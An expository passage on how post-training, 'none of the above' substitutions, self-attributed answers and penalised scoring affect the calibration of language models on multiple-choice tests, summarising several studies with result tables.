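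*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) controls for the data by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same examples in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gave good calibration. Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it did not correct the model's confidence.

A second proposed cause is the reward model used in RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct, so the language model learns to be overconfident. This evidence concerns the confidence a model states in its reply. A preference for confident wording could raise stated confidence without changing the letter probabilities, so it explains the MMLU results less directly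 than the collapse onto preferred answers does.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic data, meaning text generated by models, as the main causes of miscalibration. This seems to conflict with the Mistral result, where supervised fine-tuning did comparatively little harm, but the two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the training examples. Log loss encourages calibration on the fine-tuning data, so a model can learn to be nearly certain when the answers there are easy to predict. It may then be just as certain on harder questions.

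The template's smaller effect may have a separate cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when the template presents it as their own than when a user supplies it.

None of these explanations accounts for the difference between Llama and Gemma. Comparing finished models shows how much post-training as a whole changed their calibration, but separating the causes would require measuring calibration after each stage of training.

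### Temperature scaling

If post-training makes a model's probabilities too extreme in a uniform way, a single number can correct them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. For the question about the list of numbers, a temperature of 2.5 has this effect:

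| Letter | Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logit divided by 2.5 | Probability at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 5 | 0.644 | 2.0 | 0.413 |
| B | 76 | 4 | 0.237 | 1.6 | 0.277 |
| C | 22 | 3 | 0.087 | 1.2 | 0.186 |
| D | 23 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.8 | 0.124 |

The model's confidence in A falls from 0.644 to 0.413, but A is still the most probable letter. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so temperature scaling doesn't change the model's answers or its accuracy.

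Kadavath and colleagues tried this on models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, starting from the same base models. The models' calibration looked very poor at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that RLHF exaggerated the models' confidence in much the same way on each.

If post-training multiplies all of a model's answer logits by the same factor, the original probabilities can still be recovered. Suppose a base model's chosen letter leads each of the other three by 4 logits on an easy question and by 1.6 on a harder one. Its confidences are 0.948 and 0.623. If post-training multiplies these leads by 2.5, the confidences become 0.9999 and 0.948. Both answers now look confident, but dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original figures.

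Like other kinds of recalibration, temperature scaling cannot separate guesses from known answers if the logits do not already distinguish them. A single temperature also cannot help if a model is overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another, because raising the temperature to correct the overconfidence makes the underconfidence worse.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02 on one question, where it has ruled out two options, and 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 on another, where it clearly favours one. At a temperature of 2.5, the top-option confidence falls to 0.39 on the first question and 0.34 on the second, so the first now ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly raise or lower AUROC.

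Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of questions with known answers. This takes little computation, but it requires access to the logits or the letter probabilities, and the chosen temperature may not work well on questions unlike those in the set.

The 2022 result covers one family of models, and Kadavath and colleagues describe it as a quick experiment. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. For example, it might change which letter is most probable, or raise confidence on some questions far more than on others. So even if adjusting the temperature works well for one model, it may not work for models trained differently.

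### Repairs that retrain the model

Further training can change how confidence varies between questions, which a single temperature cannot do. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an average ECE of 0.034 and an average AUROC of 0.879 after supervised fine-tuning. The model's original training had ended with reinforcement learning, so the result suggests that training with log loss can restore calibration damaged by reinforcement learning.

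The training data covered all seven tests, along with versions in which the model evaluates answers. For mathematics and trivia questions, the model generated its own solutions and the researchers kept the correct ones for training. The ECE of 0.034 was therefore measured on tests that the fine-tuning had prepared the model for, and the error could be larger on unfamiliar ones. It also isn't directly comparable with the 0.24 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for the tuned Qwen3 4B, because the tests were different.

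Another approach is to change the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two versions of RLHF, PPO-M and PPO-C, and compares them with ordinary RLHF and with supervised fine-tuning alone. The experiments start from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and use six data sets, including four professional subjects from MMLU. If reward models do favour confidence for its own sake, this approach addresses the cause during training instead of correcting the outcome afterwards, as temperature scaling does.

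Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention a method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that uses the base model's better-calibrated probabilities to help calibrate the post-trained model. The method does not need questions with known answers, but it does need access to the base model, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

### What developers publish

There is little public information about whether post-training has damaged calibration in current commercial models, or whether developers have repaired it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports and found no calibration figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, or for the open model families DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine reports give results on dozens of capability and safety tests. The review does not cover models released since.

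Developers may have measured calibration without publishing the results, and the lack of published figures does not show that these models are overconfident. Without those figures, though, outsiders cannot check whether the pattern in GPT-4 has continued unless they test the models themselves. Researchers can do this with open models, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with versions of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Only the developers can compare GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash before and after post-training, because they have not released the base models.

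Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that publishing these figures would take little extra work. Calculating calibration requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and most existing tests already supply both. They want every test result to include a calibration score and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, much like leaving out basic training settings.

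## Questions whose correct answer has been removed

Published calibration figures would still not show whether a model recognises right answers, because an ordinary multiple-choice question always includes one and a model can score well by picking the best of the four options. Removing the right answer tests recognition directly. A model that recognises right answers should notice that none is present, while a model that only compares options will still pick the best of those left.

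### Why a wrong option's probability rises

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and the first is correct. A researcher deletes that option and asks the question again. If the other three keep their proportions, dividing each by their sum of 0.30 gives 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10. The second option's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.67, although the researcher added no information about it.

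The softmax gives this result whenever the logits of the remaining options stay the same. The 0.67 is correct as the option's chance of being right, assuming one of the three options is right. Without that assumption, the model's estimate was 0.20. Renormalised probabilities always include the assumption because they have to sum to one.

When a choice is deleted, some models come fairly close to scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models, which return a probability for each choice in a list instead of writing text. Munot deleted the most probable right choice from lists that had several. On questions about choosing software tools, one of the models, Jev, raised its average probability for the next right choice from 0.11 to 0.71. When the remaining choices had a combined probability of at least 0.1 before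 the deletion, the average result differed from the proportional prediction by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and the dataset.

If nothing replaces the deleted answer, every remaining option is wrong and accuracy is zero in every bin. The top-option ECE therefore equals the mean confidence. With three options left, this ECE cannot be lower than 0.33, however capable the model is.

Researchers therefore often replace the deleted option with "none of the above". If exactly one of the original options was right, "none of the above" is right whenever the deleted option was. A consistent model would give it the same 0.70 probability it gave the deleted option and leave the other probabilities unchanged. It would also choose "none of the above" as often as it used to choose the right answer.

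Asking whether the correct answer is missing is a slightly stricter test than asking for it to be recognised. A student who can recognise a name but not recall it would have to rule out all three wrong options to be sure the right one was missing. A model that fails this test may still have identified the correct answer when it was listed.

### Models avoid "none of the above"

The base models tested by Kadavath and colleagues were well calibrated on ordinary lettered questions. The team also tried replacing the last option of every question with "none of the above", whether or not the original option was right. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, the new option is correct on a quarter of the questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Putting five or even twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this,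 though they should have shown how often the option was right. Calibration on option D was much worse after the replacement than before, so a general preference for or against the letter D cannot explain the result.

The replacement spoils some questions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give the example of a question about the name for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus". Without it, "an embryo", the stage just before, looks close enough to be right. The team used GPT-4o to filter out such questions from MMLU and checked 200 of its decisions by hand. The agreement was 72.4%, so some unsuitable questions probably remained. (They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement.)

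They then tested 28 models on three versions of each question, with the models reasoning in writing before they answered.

| Model | Original question | "None of the above" replaces a wrong option | "None of the above" replaces the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 80.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 76.0% | 20.6% |
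| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 71.8% | 31.6% |
| Mean of all 28 | 73.8% | 67.4% | 35.0% |

Tam and colleagues describe the drop across models as 30–50%, but these figures are percentage points, and individual models lost between 16 and 60. Six models chose "none of the above" on fewer than 25% of the questions where it was right, which is worse than blind guessing. People also find such questions harder. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues that the paper cites, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

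The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and detect when it isn't among the options. A business ethics question requires the model to compare the options with one another, and one always ranks highest.

Confidence barely changed in GPT-4o-mini, the only model checked. The token probability of its chosen letter fell by an average of 0.03 when "none of the above" was the right answer. It rose by 0.01 in college mathematics and fell the most, by 0.06, in international law. These probabilities come from immediate answers, while the accuracy figures come from answers with written reasoning, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, 0.03 is very small next to the 40-percentage-point drop in the model's accuracy.

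Training can make models choose "none of the above" more often. After preference training on questions whose correct answer had been removed, Llama 3 8B correctly chose "none of the above" on 57.7% of them, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "none of the above" was wrong. The average of the two accuracies rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, so the model improved overall, but part of the gain came from choosing "none of the above" more often whether or not it was right.

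### Confidence after the answer is gone

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, ran the same test on questions about videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 68.9% of the original questions in the VideoMME benchmark correctly. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, it chose that option only 33.9% of the time. The rates for ten open models ranged from 7.9% to 40.9%. Without the option or any hint that an answer might be missing, no model objected more than 2.4% of the time.

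For six of the models, the team compared confidence in the top option before and after the replacement, and the two distributions largely overlapped. Both versions of Gemma 3 had confidence close to 1 on most questions in both cases, and the probability of "none of the above" was usually near zero. The paper charts these results without giving averages, so the exact change in confidence is unclear, but the models were clearly about as confident in a wrong option as they had been in their original answers.

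After the correct answer was removed, models were more likely to choose "none of the above" on questions they had originally answered correctly, with odds ratios from 2.7 to 5.5. For Qwen3-VL, which had the highest ratio, the published figures imply that it chose "none of the above" on only about 23% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 5% of the others.

Giving the models more frames from each video raised their accuracy on the original questions but made them less likely to detect that the correct answer was missing. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra frames make it easier to match an option, including a wrong one, to something in the video.

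Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They also had the models state their confidence, and could read the answer-letter probabilities for four of them.

| Model | Original accuracy | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, original | Stated confidence, answer removed | Option-token confidence, answer removed |
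|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 | not available |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

If these averages cover the same answers, GPT-4o's option-token probabilities have an ECE of at least 0.50, the difference between its mean confidence of 0.88 and its accuracy of 0.38. Llama's average letter probability, by contrast, was close to the minimum of 0.25, at 0.28, which would correctly suggest guessing even though its stated confidence was 0.97. But the paper gives no letter probabilities for the original questions, so Llama's may have been just as low when the right answer was present.

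The wording of the new option, "insufficient information", makes the low rates harder to interpret, since a question can contain enough information even when its correct answer is missing from the list. A model that can identify the right drug for a condition can also rule out the three listed drugs, which is a good reason not to choose that option. This may partly explain why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models, chose it less often than GPT-4o.

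### Random choices and plausible ones

Munot found that models can choose "none of the above" almost every time when a list has no other right choice. Munot tested three decision models: Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The models had to choose software tools for a request, passages that support the answer to a question, and articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated. For each list without a right choice, Munot measured the models' confidence, then added "none of the above" and counted how often they selected it.

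| Choices in the list | Selected "none of the above" | Mean confidence without that option |
|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 93–98% | 0.74–0.79 |
| Random passages | 100% | 0.49–0.71 |
| Wrong passages supplied with the question | 79–88% | 0.61–0.67 |
| Articles of the Convention | 7–37% | 0.83–0.87 |

With random tools, Jev selected "none of the above" 95% of the time when it was listed. Without that option, Jev gave an irrelevant tool an average probability of 0.78. Forced-choice probabilities can therefore be misleading, because they can't show that no tool fits, even when the model would select "none of the above" if it were listed.

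GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, counting those with and without "none of the above" together, so its figures for random choices cover only the lists it answered. Munot looked more closely at one refusal and found that the model answered once the list included either a fitting passage or "none of the above".

The wide range in the table most likely comes from differences in how plausible the wrong choices are. Suppose that "none of the above" always has a logit of 2. Against three irrelevant options with a logit of 0, it gets a probability of 0.71. If one of the three is plausible and has a logit of 4, that probability falls to 0.12. The model can reject irrelevant options without knowing the right answer, but a single plausible wrong option is enough to mislead it. The 93–100% is therefore evidence that the models can spot irrelevant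 choices, but it doesn't show that they noticed a particular answer was missing.

The comparison between random passages and those supplied with the question is the best evidence for this explanation, because the models and the task are the same. More plausible passages lowered the rate from 100% to 79–88%, much less than the drop to 7–37% on the legal lists. But the legal lists appear to come from the 153 test cases in which the court found no violation of any listed article, so Munot had no right answer to remove. The other 847 cases all had at least one violation, so it is usually reasonable to choose an article. The low legal rates may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting a court's decision as much as the wrong options.

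The video questions also fit this explanation. Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how similar each wrong option was to the removed answer and found a mean similarity of 0.78 for questions about time and 0.66 for the rest. Most of the open models chose "none of the above" less often on the questions about time. Qwen3-VL chose it 17.4% of the time overall but 2.3% of the time on temporal reasoning, though that part of the test was harder for it even before the correct answer was removed.

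*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) separates recognition from elimination more directly. It pools the options from several questions about the same text, so five four-option questions give a list of 20, and asks the model to match each question with its answer. Because the list includes right answers to related questions, a model that relied on eliminating three weak options may lose points. One that recognises the right answers should keep its score, provided each question has only one correct option in the list.

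On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.5% in the normal format and 92.3% with the shared list. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list did not cause these drops, since every text model scored at least as well as in the normal format when the team replaced the wrong options with right answers from unrelated groups.

Eltahir and colleagues then removed two of the five right answers from each group. In the normal format, with "none of these" as an option, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 10% of the questions whose right answer was missing, and Gemma 3 12B answered 56%. With the shared list, where only the instructions allowed "none", Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% and Qwen3 8B nearly 100%. Accuracy alone doesn't predict how often a model answers these questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both 75% accurate on the remaining questions, but answered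 28% and 70% of the unanswerable ones.

Some recent models are therefore much better at noticing a missing answer than the earlier results suggest. But QuALITY provides the text that contains the answer, so the model can check each option against it, whereas on MMLU the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Judging each option alone

A simple way to avoid the comparison is to show the model one option at a time and ask whether that option is correct. The true/false probabilities, P(True), do not have to sum to one across the options. A model might give four options 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. If a researcher removes the first, the other three probabilities stay the same because the model judged each option separately.

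Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model could judge single answers. They paired each question once with its right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked the model to label each answer "(A) True" or "(B) False". On BIG-Bench, the largest model was well calibrated except when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where it was overconfident. The same base model had chosen "none of the above" too rarely, but this did not mean it was unable to judge single answers, although random wrong answers are easier to reject than the most tempting ones.

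The task became harder when the model judged answers it had written itself. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. A model tends to write answers it already rates as plausible, which makes the right ones harder to tell from the wrong ones. Solved examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its other attempts helped it judge short answers.

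Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, used only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which excludes answers that depended on a preferred letter. They then asked the model about each option separately and, in another test, replaced the right answer with "none of the above". These are the results for MMLU without solved examples.

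| Model | Accepted the right option | Rejected wrong options | Chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

Llama 3 70B always picked the right option from these lists, but it accepted more than half of the wrong options when shown each one alone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that models may choose the "least incorrect" option rather than the only one they would accept as correct. GPT-4o's answers also support this. When they asked it to select every plausible option on MMLU questions it had previously got wrong, it included the right answer 90% of the time and its earlier wrong choice 91% of the time.

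The paper also compares token probabilities in four open models. The highest average confidence in a wrong option was 84% to 99% of the average confidence in the right one. This overstates how close the models' confidence in wrong options was to their confidence in right ones, because the average for wrong options covers only those the models mistakenly accepted.

The models ranked the right option first on every selected question, so these results show a problem with the level of their judgements rather than the ranking. The models may be too ready to answer "yes", in which case a stricter threshold for P(True) might reject many of the wrong options. AUROC could settle this, but accuracy at a single threshold can't.

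### Answers presented as the model's own

P(True) also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's turn of a conversation, then asked the model whether it was correct. On MMLU, P(True) was on average 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B, and was 0.076 for GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study.

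The team presented all four options in this way, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the effect comes from where the answer appears in the conversation, not from any reasoning that led the model to it. They interpret it as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model responds as if there were good grounds for any answer in its own turn. A tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result.

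Because only one option is right, a model's confidences in the four options should total about 100%. With the answers in the user's turn, the average total ranged from about 135% to 243%, depending on the method of asking for confidence. With the answers in the model's turn, it ranged from 198% to 315%. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining, but the models still place too much confidence in incompatible answers.

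For P(True), moving the answer lowered the ECE over all options by an average of 0.098. The reduction was 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B, although Qwen3 4B's confidence fell by 0.164. Moving the answer lowers confidence for right answers as well as wrong ones, and this improves calibration only where confidence was too high.

### Right answers without the question

Models can also find the right answer when the question, rather than the correct answer, has been removed. Eltahir and colleagues cite *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), in which Balepur and colleagues showed models only the options. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The title refers to two possible reasons. Artifacts are clues that test-writers leave by accident, such as making the right answer longer or more carefully worded than the others.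 Abduction would mean working out from the options what the question probably was.

Models can also answer many reading questions without the text. Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese schools, but kept the questions and options. The models lost an average of 43% of their accuracy, falling from about 91% to roughly 50%, which is still twice the rate of blind guessing. General knowledge and clues in the options may explain some of this.

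Answers guessed from test-writers' habits can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject but has learned two clues that test-writers tend to leave. On 50 questions, both clues point to the same option, which is right 80% of the time. On another 50, only one clue is present, and the option it points to is right 40% of the time. If the model gives these options probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40, it answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly with a top-option ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.71, so its confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

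Log loss also encourages this kind of calibration, whether or not the clues relate to the subject. The model in the example uses clues without recognising the answers as correct, so a high, accurate probability can reflect knowledge of how people write tests.

Hiding the question while keeping the options can reveal whether a model relies on the question to pick its answer. If its confidence in the right option stays at 0.80, the wording of the options is enough to produce that confidence. If it falls to 0.25, the model needed the question. Even then, the model may have chosen the option only as the best of the four, so a full test of whether it recognizes the right answer also has to remove that answer.

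## Deciding when to leave a question blank

Some exams deduct points for wrong answers and let test-takers leave questions blank. A blank cannot be wrong because, unlike "none of the above", it is not a claim about the options. The test-taker has to judge whether each answer is likely enough to be right to risk the deduction. When the test-taker is a model, its confidence can help with that decision if it is lower for guesses.

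### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and a blank earns nothing. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$. This is better than a blank when it is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Without a penalty, the break-even point is zero, so even a blind guess is worth making. A penalty of 1/3 raises it to 1/4, the success rate of a blind guess among four options. The break-even point is 1/2 for a penalty of 1 and 2/3 for a penalty of 2.

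The five imaginary test-takers show what the rule does. Clara gets 57 of 60 answers right with a confidence of 0.95, and 10 of 40 guesses right with a confidence of 0.25. David and Emma give the same answers, but David's confidence is always 0.95 and Emma's is always 0.67. Anna and Ben guess on everything, Anna with a confidence of 0.25 and Ben with 0.90. If each of them applies the rule to their own confidence, they get these scores:

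| Test-taker | No penalty | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 25 | 0 | −50 | −125 |
| Clara | 67 | 56 | 54 | 51 |
| David | 67 | 56 | 34 | 1 |
| Emma | 67 | 56 | 34 | 1 |

With a penalty of 1 or 2, Clara leaves blank the 40 questions she would have to guess on. She gives up 10 lucky answers and avoids 30 wrong ones. Emma is perfectly calibrated but does no better than David, because her confidence is above the break-even point on every question. With a penalty of 1/3, all three get the same score, since 40 blind guesses earn 10 points and lose 10.

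The rule depends on the true chance of being right, which an overconfident test-taker overstates. If Clara raised her two confidences to 0.99 and 0.90, she would answer every question under the rule. But someone who had marked a few of her earlier answers would notice that those at 0.90 were usually wrong, and could raise the threshold to 0.95. Overconfidence can therefore be harmless here if guesses still have lower confidence than other answers. AUROC roughly measures whether they do.

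### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the question, because some answer always has a chance of earning a point. Given the same knowledge, a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits when it is uncertain, so developers who optimise for such tests will end up with models that guess.

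In a review of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains false statements. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

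Kalai and colleagues argue that confident falsehoods are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They propose adding penalties to existing benchmarks and stating them in each question. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and that it would lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This is the break-even rule solved for the penalty. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT and GRE.

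Kalai, Nachum and colleagues returned to the proposal in a May 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They now call these tests "open rubric" evaluations. Stating the penalty matters because the best trade-off between errors and blanks depends on that penalty. If it is secret, luck could decide whether a model that leaves many blanks outscores one that leaves few.

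The 2025 paper concedes that any standard penalty for a wrong answer is somewhat arbitrary, because the penalty should ideally match the harm the answer does in practice, which varies with the user and the task. It also concedes that the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" treat a small slip the same as a serious error, and leave out other ways to express uncertainty, such as hedging or asking a question.

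Another drawback is that a single penalty tests confidence at only one threshold. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer when the threshold is 0.5. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They agree that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, but they change the training reward instead of the test. The model states a confidence along with its answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score for that confidence.

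The two approaches are more closely related than they look. Take the test with threshold $t$ and multiply all its scores by $1-t$, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. A right answer now earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is $y-t$ in both cases. A model with confidence $q$ answers whenever $t$ is below $q$, so its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

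$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = qy - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[\,y - (q-y)^2\Bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence, so averaging the penalised test over every threshold gives a reward for correctness minus the Brier score. Unlike the Brier score, the penalised test doesn't require a numerical confidence, only that the model answer or abstain.

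### Twenty marked questions and fourteen chat models

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues tested whether penalised scoring could work with overconfident models. Among their 14 chat models, the more accurate ones tended to have higher AUROCs, but not reliably lower calibration errors. If a model is usually more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, leaving questions blank below a suitable confidence threshold should improve its score, even when its confidences are too high.

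The five tests were ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The researchers took up to 6,000 questions from each and used two wordings of the prompt, which made almost 600,000 prompts in total. The models always had to answer, and the researchers afterwards counted an answer as blank if the probability of its letter was below a threshold.

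They couldn't use the theoretical thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3, because the models' probabilities were too high. Instead, they picked 20 questions at random, checked which of the model's answers were right, and chose the threshold that gave the best score on those 20. The table shows the scores on the remaining questions, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Penalty of 1: answers all | Penalty of 1: with blanks | Share blank | Penalty of 2: answers all | Penalty of 2: with blanks | Share blank |
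|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 9.6% | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0% | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 30.8% | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | 31.2% | −24.3 | 10.3 | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | −19.0 | −6.4 | 37.2% | −78.5 | −6.6 | 87.3% |
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 | −1.1 | 81.5% | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95.2% |

The largest improvements are the least impressive. Falcon 7B gained 110 points with a penalty of 2, but only because it left almost every question blank, and leaving them all blank would have scored slightly higher. With an AUROC of 51.8%, its confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to keep.

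GPT-3.5 Turbo provides better evidence. With a penalty of 2, it scored 1.7 when it answered everything and 27.0 with the threshold, while answering nothing would have scored 0. These figures imply that about 90% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 67% of all its answers. But the threshold also turned roughly half of its right answers into blanks. With a penalty of 1, the most accurate models had little to gain from the threshold because most of their answers were already above the break-even point.

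Choosing the threshold from 20 questions worked nearly as well as choosing it from half of all the questions, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 27.0 to 27.6 and Llama 3 70B's from 46.5 to 48.4. Using ten questions was less reliable. With a penalty of 2, Mixtral 8x7B scored 15.8 with a threshold chosen from 20 questions but only 4.9 with one chosen from 10, which is worse than the 7.1 it got by answering everything. Even a threshold chosen from 20 questions could lower the score on a single test. On ARC-Challenge, with a penalty of 1, leaving questions blank lowered Mistral 7B's score from 41.9 to 35.2.

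AUROC also varied by question type, averaging 71.9% on ARC-Challenge and 57.9% on WinoGrande, although WinoGrande was not unusually hard to answer. Plaut and colleagues suspect that its deliberately tricky sentences mislead models without making them less confident. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 77.7% on WinoGrande.

These models are all more than two years old. Two 2026 studies test parts of the same pattern on newer models, but each analyses only four, too few to re-estimate the correlations with model accuracy.

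### A medical exam where blanks never paid

Doctors in Spain who want to train in a specialty take a national exam called the MIR. A right answer scores 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$ points on average, so the break-even point is 25%. In the published results, the scores are divided by three, which gives the penalty of 1/3 from the earlier example.

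*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 1,552 four-option questions from the eight exams between 2018 and 2025. The models were Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 with additional medical training. They answered with an option number, without writing out any reasoning first and without being told the scoring rule. The team rescaled the probabilities of the four option numbers to sum to one and used the largest as the model's confidence.

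| Model | Accuracy, 2018–2024 | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, 2025 | ECE, 2025 | AUROC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.6% | 0.988 | 0.234 | 0.792 | 76.8% | 0.222 | 0.854 |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.9% | 0.941 | 0.214 | 0.799 | 77.8% | 0.163 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.2% | 0.972 | 0.221 | 0.790 | 78.9% | 0.186 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.6% | 0.913 | 0.297 | 0.748 | 65.5% | 0.261 | 0.830 |

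On the exams up to 2024, each model's ECE is almost exactly its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so nearly all the error is overconfidence. AUROC is still well above 0.5, as it was for the better models in the 2024 study. All four models were released before the 2025 exam took place, so they can't have seen its questions in training. They did at least as well on it as on the earlier exams, so memorised answers don't explain the results.

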